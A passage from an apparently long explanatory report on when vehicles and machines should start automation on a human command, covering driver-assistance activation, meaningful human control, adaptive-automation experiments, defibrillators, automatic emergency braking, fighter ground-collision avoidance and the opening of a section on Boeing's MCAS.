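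Acceptance is also a poor guide to safety, since people may accept a dangerous feature or reject a useful one. The finding about restricted control counts as much against permission checks as in favour of commands. The argument does support a driver's freedom to leave the feature off. According to The Wall Street Journal, Ford had more than 40 people try General Motors' Super Cruise in 2018 and recorded that drivers worried about becoming "too complacent or lazy" with the system active. A driver with that worry has a good reason not to press the button, and no permission check would detect that worry.

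On balance, the driver's private knowledge is the most reliable of the five reasons, because improving the check can never fully replace it. The driver's second judgement could be more valuable, but only if drivers actually make one, which depends a good deal on the design of the button.

### What makes a command deliberate

A deliberate command needs a control that does only one thing, is unlikely to be triggered by accident, and clearly shows whether the feature has started. In the Gothenburg car, the driver started Level 2 by pressing one button on the left of the steering wheel. To start Level 3, the driver had to hold down two buttons at once, one on each side of the wheel, while a bar on the display filled up. An accidental press of a thumb could start Level 2 but would be very unlikely to start Level 3. Holding both buttons also kept the driver's hands at the wheel while the driver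 and the car changed roles.

The same gesture was a poor way to end Level 3. Novakazi and colleagues describe two cases in which drivers answered a takeover request by repositioning their hands on the wheel without pressing the buttons. For safety, the researchers had told participants not to take over by braking or steering, because someone else was secretly driving the car. In an ordinary car, drivers should be able to stop the automation with less effort than it takes to start it.

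Drivers also have to find the right control. The Wall Street Journal reports that in a 2019 study of Ford's system during its development, more than half the drivers failed to engage the correct cruise control button. Ford says it improved the dashboard graphics and messages before launch, and that nearly all subjects in pre-launch tests understood the critical parts after a single drive. Both could be true, but customers take their first drive on a real road, when they may not yet understand the system.

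A small light is weak confirmation that a system has started. In Ford's 2018 trial of Super Cruise, 80% of drivers missed the first flashing green light, which warned them to take back control of the wheel, though they noticed later warnings. General Motors says the trial does not reflect its current system. Drivers would probably notice a light more often if they expected it after pressing a button, but the driver who let go of the Tesla's wheel had also just given a command and had a display to look at. Most confirmations signal only success, so an inattentive driver may not notice that one is missing. A car could confirm a start with both a sound and a distinct light, and give an equally distinct signal when a start fails.

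Using one gesture for several modes weakens the command, because the driver has not chosen between them. If a car's cruise control button can start either hands-on or hands-free steering depending on the road, the driver is only asking for "assistance" and has to look at the display to learn which mode has started.

Habits from one car can also mislead a driver in another. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, compared the owner's manuals of nine brands and found different combinations of buttons, levers and pedals for switching cruise control and lane keeping on and off. Which function the brake cancels also differs by brand and model. In an online survey, they then asked 838 people who would be in control after the driver of a Level 2 car pressed the brake. About 87% said the driver would control the speed, but only 77% said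 the driver would control the steering. People who expected the car to keep steering are wrong about cars where braking cancels everything, but right about cars where lane keeping stays on.

Automatic resumption after an override is particularly confusing because the driver has to know which functions the override cancelled, which went to standby, and which kept running. Requiring a new command each time would remove this uncertainty.

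Habitual pressing is harder to prevent through design. After several hundred uneventful starts, a driver may press as soon as the light comes on, as people click through a software licence. The command still identifies who started the feature, but the 70% in the calculation may have fallen to 10% or less. Manufacturers could check their records for this by measuring how long drivers wait after the light comes on and whether they decline more often in rain or near roadworks. If drivers press equally fast everywhere, they are probably not making a second judgement.

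### Meaningful human control

A button press may or may not provide what researchers call "meaningful human control". The term comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons and has since spread to cars and surgical robots. As Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, it describes how people can control a machine they are not operating from moment to moment.

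Calvert draws on two conditions proposed by Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. *Tracing* requires at least one person who can control the system and is morally responsible for what it does. *Tracking* requires the system to act in line with human reasons and intentions. A start command helps with tracing because it identifies a person, although a driver who presses the button and then falls asleep is no longer in control. It does little for tracking, since a car that steers towards roadworkers is not following the driver's intentions, no matter who started it.

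Some researchers test human control in the middle of a drive. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated Level 2 car heads for a collision with a motorcycle without warning the driver, and only the driver can prevent it.

Calvert also describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons, each with a rough counterpart in cars. In "boxed autonomy", a person confines the system to set limits, as a permission check does. In "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event, which would include every start. In "supervised autonomy", a person watches throughout and intervenes when necessary, as a Level 2 driver does. A hands-free feature that requires both a permission check and a start command uses all three policies. The command cannot make up for poor supervision later.

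Critics object that the idea of human control is too vague to guide anyone. Horowitz and Scharre complained in 2015 that people used the term without agreeing on what it meant or how to apply it. Ekelhof argued that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the setting in which people apply them. The criticism is fair here, because "under human control" could describe either a driver who presses a button at every start or a car that starts itself within limits an engineer set two years ago.

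Ekelhof suggests recognising that control is distributed. In military decisions, people who never touch the weapon still affect what it does, and engineers, regulators and safety staff similarly affect what a car does. Calvert and colleagues have tried to measure this by scoring how much meaningful control each person involved can exert. A score may give false precision, but to calculate one, a designer must name the people involved and state what each can do.

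### Commands given in advance or from a distance

With distributed control, a person can give the command long before the system starts or from far away. Whether such a command is still worth requiring depends on which of the five reasons still apply.

A driver might press a button once, before leaving home, and let the car start and stop its hands-free feature throughout the trip. The driver has chosen to use the feature and could have declined, but gave the command before seeing cones on the road or hearing about a flood, so the command reflects no judgement about them. It also doesn't alert the driver each time the feature starts or stops, which is a serious drawback in a Level 2 car because the driver's job changes each time. One command per trip would be more reasonable in a Level 4 car that can stop itself safely and never needs the occupant to take over, since the occupant's job stays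 the same.

A standing preference to start whenever the feature is available is weaker still. The driver may have set it months earlier, and another family member may be driving today. In the calculation, nobody declines any of the 20 wrong starts in advance, so all 20 go ahead unless the driver notices and cancels. The setting records consent, which has some value, but the car itself determines when to activate the feature. Designers should therefore treat and justify this as self-activation. They could also attach the preference to a driver profile and ask for it again after a software update that adds new kinds of road.

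A remote operator can give a fresh command for every start and still judge very little. Suppose one operator serves 30 vehicles, and each requests a start four times an hour. That is 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each if the operator does nothing else. An operator who sees only the picture from the vehicle's own camera will tend to miss what the vehicle failed to detect, such as a lorry hidden in fog. The operator may have better information from other sources, such as reports of a road closure from other vehicles or the police, and the screen should show that first.

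A single mistaken remote command can also affect many vehicles. If an operator wrongly clears 50 vehicles for a flooded road with one click, all 50 may start, whereas 50 drivers would each have a chance to notice the water on arrival. A batch command therefore needs a stricter check than a command to one vehicle, and each vehicle should still run its own tests before it moves.

The passenger in a driverless taxi commands the journey by choosing a destination and perhaps pressing a button to set off, but the company's system chooses the roads, lanes and speeds. Holding the passenger responsible for whether the taxi is within its operating conditions would be unreasonable, because the passenger has no duty to watch the road and probably does not know what the conditions are. The company's engineers, dispatchers and safety staff control whether the taxi stays within them. Waymo's staff, for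 example, withheld permission for the whole fleet when they restricted its use of motorways after the closed-lane events.

The passenger's start button is still useful because the passenger may know that a friend is halfway through the door, a coat is caught in it, or someone inside feels ill. A company that asks the passenger to confirm the start should ask about those things and leave road conditions to the people and sensors that can assess them.

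## Experiments on who should start the automation

Some of the reasons for requiring a human command are claims about how people behave, such as that drivers notice a change of roles more readily when they cause it themselves. Psychologists have tested such claims by letting some people control when automation starts while a machine controls it for others. Many of the experiments use simplified flying tasks.

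Researchers call automation *adaptable* when it starts on a human command and *adaptive* when the system starts it without one. However, *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), a review of 14 studies, found that some researchers count automation under the person's control as a form of adaptive automation.

### What can trigger a start

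An adaptive system needs a trigger. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, a NASA-funded report, describe four main kinds:

- *Critical events.* The automation starts when something specified happens, for example when an aircraft detects anti-aircraft radar. This is simple, but it takes no account of how well the operator is coping.
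- *Performance.* The automation starts when the operator's work falls below a set standard. The system needs a lot of data on how well operators normally do.
- *Physiology.* The automation responds to signals such as heart rate, pupil size or brain activity. These are available even when the operator is thinking hard but doing little that a computer could observe.
- *Models of the operator.* The automation starts when a model predicts that a person in this situation will need help.

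Performance triggers are hard to get right. Sauer tested several on data from people running a simulated industrial process, and none was convincingly effective. They were better at avoiding misses than false alarms, so they tended to start the automation when nobody needed help.

All but the first of these triggers are about the operator. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) uses a wider classification that also includes the state of the machine, the surroundings, the task, and the time and place. A feature designed for motorways depends mainly on surroundings and place, but few of the experiments below used these as triggers.

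### Hancock's pilots

In *On the Process of Automation Transition in Multitask Human-Machine System*, Hancock (2007) had 32 experienced pilots track a target, monitor systems and manage fuel at the same time. Automation of the tracking could start in four ways: the system started it on its own, the system started it unless the pilot vetoed it, the system started it once the pilot approved, or the pilot started it without prompting.

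When the system acted alone, the effect on tracking differed from that of all three other methods. Pilots were also more tired, and Hancock concluded that handling several tasks at once is more demanding when the system controls the switch. The system still chose when to switch in the veto condition, so part of the burden may come from having no say, which a veto would remove as effectively as a button would.

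*The Effects of Automation Invocation Procedure and Dynamic Display Relocation on Performance* (Hancock, 2007) reports a companion experiment with less consistent results. Professional pilots either started the automation themselves or had the system start it. When fuel management was automated, they tracked more accurately and steadily if the system had started the automation. But when tracking was automated, they managed fuel more steadily if they had started the automation themselves.

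Hancock concluded that the operator should start automation unless incapacitated. This may be right, but the results support it only weakly, because one of the two comparisons favoured letting the system start it.

### The NASA experiments

Bailey and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 40 students, and analysed data from 36 in each. The students used a joystick to keep a circle on cross-hairs, watched four gauges for failures and kept two fuel tanks at a set level. Only the joystick task switched between manual and automatic control. After each of three 15-minute trials, the screen went blank and the students had to recall the readings of some surrounding instruments.

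In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp measured brain activity in three frequency bands. A computer combined them into an index of engagement, which it recalculated every two seconds:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

The system was designed to keep engagement steady by taking over the tracking when the index was high and handing it back when the index was low. In the second experiment, which used no electrodes, students could press the space bar as often as they liked to make the tracking automatic for ten seconds.

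Half the students in each experiment had no influence over the switches. Each was *yoked* to a student in the other half, meaning that they received the same switches at the same times. A student who controlled the automation might do badly because of having to decide when to switch, because frequent switching is disruptive, or because of the time spent in each mode. The yoked student has the same switches and the same minutes of automation but makes no decisions, so the last two causes can't explain a difference in performance between the pair. In the first experiment, the same design isolates the benefit of timing the switches to a person's own brain activity.

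| Who or what set the schedule | Reported workload | Fuel-management error | Instrument readings recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own brain activity | 58.6 | 159.8 | 68% |
| Another student's brain activity | 63.3 | 146.3 | 61% |
| The student, pressing a key | 73.5 | 182.8 | 64% |
| Another student, pressing a key | 60.5 | 127.7 | 71% |

Students who pressed the key reported more workload and managed fuel worse than their yoked partners. The partners should have been at a disadvantage because their system switched at moments that suited someone else, but the burden of deciding when to switch apparently outweighed this. Students with the key also reported more workload than those whose brain activity controlled the system, though Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between these groups.

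The students who asked for the automation most often did worst at the tracking task. Bailey and colleagues suggest that deciding when to use it distracted them, but tracking badly could instead have led them to ask for help more often.

The ten-second limit also matters. Each press made the tracking automatic for ten seconds, and then the student had to take the joystick again. Most students kept the tracking automatic for only about 7% of the time, or roughly 19 presses over 45 minutes. This is much more work than pressing a button once for half an hour of motorway driving, and Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer period might have been more suitable.

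The brain-based system most clearly benefited people prone to complacency, as measured by a questionnaire about their attitudes to automated devices. Among yoked students in the first experiment, those prone to complacency recalled fewer instrument readings than the others. When the switches followed the students' own brain activity, the two types recalled about equally well. Each of these four groups had only about nine people, and the comparison is with yoked students rather than students who had a key. However, the journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), reports better awareness of instrument settings with the brain-based system than with the key.

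An earlier experiment by Prinzel and colleagues found that a brain-based system improved tracking by about 15% compared with tracking entirely by hand. This comparison tested whether some automation helps, not who should start it.

Hancock's pilots found the task more demanding when the system controlled the switching, whereas the NASA students found it more demanding when they controlled the switching themselves. A better trigger can't fully explain the students' lower workload under system control, because the yoked students also reported low workload even though their switches were unrelated to their own state. Professional pilots may mind losing control more than students do, or the repeated key presses may have been unusually tiresome.

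### Not knowing that the automation is on

The on-road studies of mode confusion could not compare automation started by the driver with automation started by the car. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) comes closer to that comparison, but it used a fictional water system.

In the first experiment, 17 students kept two reservoirs at safe levels, clicked on a bar when it turned red, and reset gauges that rose too high. Only the gauge task could be automated. If a student tried to reset a gauge while the computer was handling the gauges, Montgomery counted a mode error.

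When students controlled the switching, they made such errors on 1.4% of the display updates that occurred while the gauges were automated. The rate was about 6% when the computer started the automation and the student ended it, and about 9% when the computer did both. Students made more errors when the computer started the automation even though it sounded a tone and changed the display at every switch.

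However, the students in control missed more gauges. They and the computer together caught 86% of the high readings, compared with 95% under the best method in which the computer started the automation. Much of this difference arose because the computer handled the gauges for longer when it started the automation. The students also had a reason to keep the task, because they earned no points for gauges the computer reset.

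A second experiment, with 18 students, added a compromise. The computer signalled when to switch in either direction, but the mode changed only when the student pressed a key. If the student ignored the signal, the mode display turned from white to blue, and later to green, yellow and red. With this method, 90% of the high readings were caught, compared with 86% when students acted alone and 95% when the computer started the automation.

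Mode errors were now no more common with two-way switching than when the computer only started the automation. Montgomery suggests that pressing the key kept students aware of the mode. This explanation is tentative because it relies on comparing two experiments with different students. The comparison is still the best evidence here for having a car offer to start a feature and wait for the driver, and it supports the argument that people are more likely to notice a change they cause.

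### Later comparisons and reviews

In a newer experiment, reported in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), 27 people assembled gearboxes with a real robot arm. For six, the arm slowed when they came within 75 centimetres and stopped at 25. Another eleven used buttons to choose among three speeds, and the other ten had a fixed speed.

People who could change the robot's speed with buttons felt more autonomy than those with a fixed speed, but also found the task more demanding. They changed the speed only about once on average. People whose robot adjusted itself reported more "flow", or absorption in the work, than the fixed-speed group, and had the fastest production times. The experimenters varied the robot's speed, though, so the faster production is weak evidence of how well the workers performed. The groups were very small, and the researchers found that no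 option was consistently best.

The same paper describes a disagreement about research priorities. Gloria Calhoun, who has worked on both kinds of automation, argued in 2022 for leaving authority with people and studying how to make their controls efficient. She found about ten times as many publications on adaptive automation as on adaptable automation. The number of successful adaptive systems may therefore partly reflect how often researchers chose to build them.

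Saghafian and colleagues also found conflicting results in their review. One study found better performance and lower workload when the system decided. Another also found better overall performance when the system decided, but lower workload, better awareness and more trust when the person did. The results may differ partly because the first study measured workload objectively as well as asking people about it. Six of the 14 studies were about cars, but the review does not combine them into an estimate for driving.

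The broadest recent review is Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, which combines 35 studies from a search covering January 2000 to August 2025. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Positive figures favour automation that changes during the task over fixed automation or manual work:

| Outcome | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
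|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, not stated |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average person with changing automation reports a lower workload than about 69% of people without it. That is a worthwhile benefit, but the review counts a system as "adaptive" whether the user or the system switches the automation. These averages therefore support flexible automation in general, without showing who should start it.

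In the review, triggers based on the operator's state had the largest benefits, and those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent. Johnson notes that people can feel corrected by a performance trigger, and may worry about the machine taking over when they falter. The review recommends showing people why the automation has changed and letting them override it quickly. It also suggests that a system could ask before it steps in, much like Montgomery's compromise.

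### Defibrillators with and without a button

Public defibrillators allow a more direct comparison, because manufacturers sell almost the same device with and without a final human command. A rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the heart rhythm. It permits a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can correct, such as ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Both types determine whether to permit a shock, according to St John, the New Zealand ambulance charity. A semi-automatic model then waits for the rescuer to press a button, while a fully automatic one delivers the shock by itself.

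With both semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators, a person chooses to switch the device on and attach the pads. A semi-automatic defibrillator also requires the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock. The main justification for the button is that, according to St John Ambulance's *Semi vs fully automatic Defibrillator*, it lets the rescuer make a final check that nobody is touching the patient. The device may not detect this contact.

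Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, tested whether untrained people make that check. They randomly assigned 176 people to use one of the two types of defibrillator and had a bystander touch the arm of the patient manikin. In the 150 cases they could analyse, both rescuer and bystander were clear of the manikin during the shock in 34% of cases with the fully automatic model and 18% with the semi-automatic one, which has a shock button (someone was touching the manikin in 67 of those 82 cases).

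The fully automatic model gave extra instructions, which may explain why it did better. Rescuers using the semi-automatic model also interacted less with the bystander, perhaps because they were concentrating on the button. Whatever the reason, having to press the button didn't get rescuers to make the final check that is the reason for requiring it. A semi-automatic model with better instructions might do better.

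Having the user press a button to deliver the shock can save time, at least for some people. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 first-year medical students on a manikin, half with a semi-automatic defibrillator, which has a shock button, and half with an automatic one. Without instruction, students took an average of 77.5 seconds to deliver a shock with the semi-automatic model and 85.2 with the automatic one. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the averages were 55.0 and 59.6 seconds. The automatic model waited three seconds longer by design, which explains only part of the difference.

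After the lecture, every student with the semi-automatic model delivered a shock, but three of the 118 with the automatic model did not. The voice prompts confused them, and they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button. This is a form of mode confusion caused by removing a command that people expected to give.

These failures probably matter more than the 4.6-second delay. Beckers and colleagues cite an estimate that each minute's delay lowers survival by 10%. If that means ten percentage points, a 4.6-second delay lowers survival by less than one point, whereas a patient who gets no shock may lose the whole benefit of defibrillation.

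Requiring the rescuer to press a button also makes delays less predictable. *Semi-Automatic vs. Fully Automatic AEDs*, a blog post by the defibrillator maker Avive, gives times from attaching the pads to the first shock for groups of 68 and 82 people, apparently those in Hosmans's experiment. The fully automatic model took 22 seconds on average, with a range of 18 to 29, while the semi-automatic one took 24 on average, with a range of 11 to 99.

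There is less evidence from real patients. *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* compared ambulance technicians using the two types of device in neighbouring communities. The time from placing the leads to the shock was 16.6 seconds with fully automatic devices and 44.3 seconds with semi-automatic ones. In the fully automatic group, 26% of patients survived to leave hospital, compared with none in the semi-automatic group. Having to press a button cannot plausibly explain so large a difference, because on the same estimate a 28-second delay would lower survival by about five percentage points. Chance or other differences between the communities probably account for much of the rest, since nobody assigned the devices at random. The semi-automatic devices were also better at detecting ventricular fibrillation, so the two types differed in their permission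 checks as well as in whether the technician or the device triggered the shock.

### What carries over to driving

Montgomery's finding about mode errors is the most relevant to cars. A driver has more to look at than a student at a screen, so a tone and a change on the display may be even easier to miss. Mode errors could also have worse consequences in a Level 2 car, because a driver has to keep supervising the steering, whereas the students could safely forget about a gauge that the computer was handling.

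The extra workload in the NASA experiments applies less to driving, because a driver may start a motorway feature only twice in a trip. A car that lights a symbol when the feature is available also saves the driver from working out when to ask for it. The workload could return if the feature drops out at every faded lane line and the driver has to press the button again each time.

The participants were not typical drivers. Hancock used professional pilots, and Montgomery excluded students who did poorly in a preliminary test. Montgomery's monitoring periods lasted less than ten minutes, too short to produce the boredom of a long motorway journey or the habits drivers form over months.

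A larger difficulty is that the flight and reservoir experiments had no equivalent of starting the automation in unsuitable conditions. The computer could track the target or reset the gauges equally well at any moment, so a badly timed start was merely unhelpful. Participants had to judge whether they needed help, whereas a driver has to judge whether the road is suitable. The results therefore don't show how often a driver would catch a mistake by the permission check. Defibrillator use is closer to the driver's situation, because the rescuer is supposed to notice a danger that the device cannot detect. In Hosmans's experiment, most rescuers did not act on that danger.

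Using a driver's workload to trigger automation could be harmful. Drivers are busiest in situations such as roadworks, heavy rain and complicated junctions, many of which are outside a motorway feature's operating conditions. A car that began steering because its driver seemed overloaded would tend to do so where the feature was least suitable, unless a separate check of the road prevented it.

A better experiment would put three groups of ordinary drivers in a simulator with the same feature. The first group would start it themselves, the second would confirm when the car offered it, and the third would have a version that starts itself. For each driver in a fourth group, the feature could start wherever a matched driver in the first group had pressed the button. On a few stretches, the permission check would wrongly allow the feature to start, for example just before a line of cones. Researchers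 could count how many drivers declined or cancelled the start, and how many did not realise that the car was steering.

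## When a machine should start itself

The best argument against requiring a human command for every start is that the requirement does no good if nobody can give the command in time. Everyone in those experiments had time to press a key, but a driver who is about to hit something may not.

### A stopped vehicle 45 metres ahead

Suppose a car is following a lorry at 30 m/s, about 67 mph. The lorry swerves, and a stopped vehicle appears 45 metres ahead. On a dry road the car can brake at 8 m/s², which means it loses 8 m/s of speed every second. If u is the initial speed, a the deceleration and d the distance, the impact speed v follows from

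v² = u² − 2ad = 30² − 2 × 8 × 45 = 180

If the brakes come on immediately, the car hits the vehicle at about 13 m/s, or 30 mph. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers all 45 metres before braking and hits the vehicle at 30 m/s. Crash energy depends on the square of the speed, so immediate braking removes 80% of that energy.

No real system brakes instantly. With a delay of t seconds (up to 1.5), the formula becomes v² = 180 + 480t. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the obstacle and build up brake pressure, the vehicle would hit at 18 m/s, with 36% of its original energy. That is far better than waiting for the driver. A "brake now" button would be pointless, because a driver quick enough to press it could press the brake pedal instead.

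Earlier detection gives the driver a chance to act. From 30 m/s, the car needs 56 metres to stop once the brakes are applied, or 101 metres if the driver first takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car detects the obstacle more than 101 metres away, a warning is enough for a driver who responds promptly. Between 101 and 56 metres, only automatic braking can prevent the crash, and below 56 metres it can only make the crash less severe. At this speed, the argument for self-activation applies to about the last three and a half seconds, plus any earlier moment when the driver ignores the warning.

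### Inagaki's argument

The principle that a human operator must always have final authority over automation has wide support in aviation. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, accepts that the principle is reasonable but doubts that it is best on every occasion. He cites William Rouse's 1988 argument that people need help most when they are too busy to ask for it, and that someone who can spare the attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

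Inagaki uses a ten-level scale of automation, which is separate from SAE International's levels for cars. The human has final authority only up to level 5, where the computer can't act without the human's approval. At level 6, the computer acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards.

He tested the principle on an engine failure during take-off. Before each take-off, the pilots have a decision speed, V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If an engine fails below V1, they should abort. At or above V1, they should take off and then make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to stop. At 140 knots, a plausible V1 for an airliner, the aircraft covers about 144 metres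 of runway in two seconds.

Inagaki's mathematical model makes three assumptions:

- The sensor that reports an engine failure sometimes gives a false alert.
- The pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost, which varies with the situation.

The model then compares the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer decides. Inagaki proved that neither should always have authority. The pilot should decide well below V1, while the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

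The proof depends on its assumptions about the pilot and the sensor. If pilots never hesitated, there would be no argument for letting the computer decide near V1, and if the sensor often gave false alerts, the computer would often be wrong too. But the model does show that whether the pilot or the computer should decide can change within a few seconds during the same take-off.

The pilot has to interpret an "engine failure" message, because it means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead, but in later experiments he and two colleagues found that improving the display did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between pilot and computer.

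The right level of automation also depends on what the designer wants to reduce. Inagaki describes a simulation of a pipe rupture in a nuclear power plant. In it, level 6 gave the shortest expected time to complete the emergency steps, while level 7 put the least mental workload on the operator.

Inagaki also cautions that computers fail and that an operator who has to watch for a wrong start takes on extra work. He warns that designs for cars must differ from designs for aircraft, because drivers may have little training and may not know what automation their cars contain.

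### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors to detect an imminent collision. It warns the driver, brakes if the driver does not, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 rule requiring it in future cars. The rule cites estimates by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, that AEB cuts front-to-rear crashes by 50% and that versions that detect pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. These figures cover crashes of all severities, so they do not mean that AEB halves deaths.

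Needless braking can also cause a crash, especially if another vehicle is close behind. The threshold rule used earlier for permission checks applies here too, but with very different values. Suppose that preventing a crash does 50 times as much good as a needless stop does harm. Braking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above 1/51, or about 2%. But at exactly that threshold, the car would brake needlessly 50 times for each crash it prevented, and many drivers would want to switch the system off. Designers can make the car wait for stronger evidence, since a driver who means to swerve will usually have done so by the last second. However, as the braking formula shows, every tenth of a second of waiting raises the impact speed.

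The evidence on false braking is poor. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints of braking with nothing in the road. Some of those lorries came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers have also blamed guardrails on bends and shadows from overpasses, according to an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, *NHTSA*. The investigation was still open in November 2026. Calculating how often false braking happens from complaints would also require a count of miles driven, and lorries differ from cars in weight and in how they brake.

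Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) is the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in light vehicles. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires AEB to operate between 10 and 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In tests with a stopped vehicle, the car must avoid contact at speeds up to 80 km/h without help from the driver. From 70 to 100 km/h, it must avoid contact when the driver also brakes about one second after the warning. The car in the example, at 108 km/h, would have to brake but would not have to stop in time.

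The standard checks for false braking with track tests, using equipment such as a steel plate like those that cover trenches in roadworks. The system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking, about 2.5 m/s², to the driver's own. These tests cover one well-known cause of false braking but do little to check how the system responds to shadows or bends.

Carmakers may allow automatic emergency braking (AEB) to be turned off only in a few cases, including police vehicles, towing, and low-range four-wheel drive, and it must normally come back on the next time the vehicle is started. These limits are much stricter than Ford's current practice of letting drivers disable the system. AEB must also monitor itself for faults, including a blocked sensor, and display a warning when it cannot meet the standard. Carmakers don't have to let the driver cancel braking once it has begun, but many cars allow this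 if the driver steers or presses the accelerator firmly.

Most manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the proposal. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its risks.

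Carmakers want larger changes. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The group argues that cars cannot realistically stop from 62 mph for a vehicle ahead and that the standard would make braking erratic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

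NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. The two sides disagree about how well the system must perform and how many false stops that would cause, but neither is asking for a human command before the brakes come on.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force lets a computer take control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then returns control, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*.

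In 2016, a student in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor in another aircraft repeatedly called "recover" over the radio. The student could not have pressed a button or responded to a warning, but Auto GCAS pulled the jet up less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

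Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, so they would not tolerate a system that reacted to every steep descent. The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, and it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.

In one aircraft collision-avoidance system, preventing collisions is the lowest priority. According to an introduction by the FAA VAIL Project, the system does nothing unless it can confirm that the danger is real and that acting would make things safer. Frequent unneeded pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, and pilots who switched the system off would lose its protection.

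Auto GCAS therefore waits until the last moment to take control, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and the pilot can override it. Waiting gives the pilot as long as possible to act and makes false alarms less likely. A pilot who pulls up hard after the warning keeps control, which puts the system at level 6 on Inagaki's scale.

The Air Force finished its development tests in 2010 with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. The system entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the higher figure may be more recent. Both totals depend on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is harder to accept when the pilot was late to react than when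 the pilot was unconscious. They also leave out how often the system acted when it was not needed.

A design that works in a fighter may not suit another aircraft. When researchers tested a version of ground collision avoidance for small civilian aircraft, it activated unnecessarily on over 30% of flights, especially around airports. An aircraft must descend towards the ground to land, so the same kind of trigger needs different operating conditions near airports.

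### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted without a command, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward and higher. As a result, its nose tended to rise in some manual flying with the flaps up and at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

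Boeing added MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like the older 737, which would also help airlines avoid simulator training for their pilots. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was high. Engineers expected this combination to be rare.

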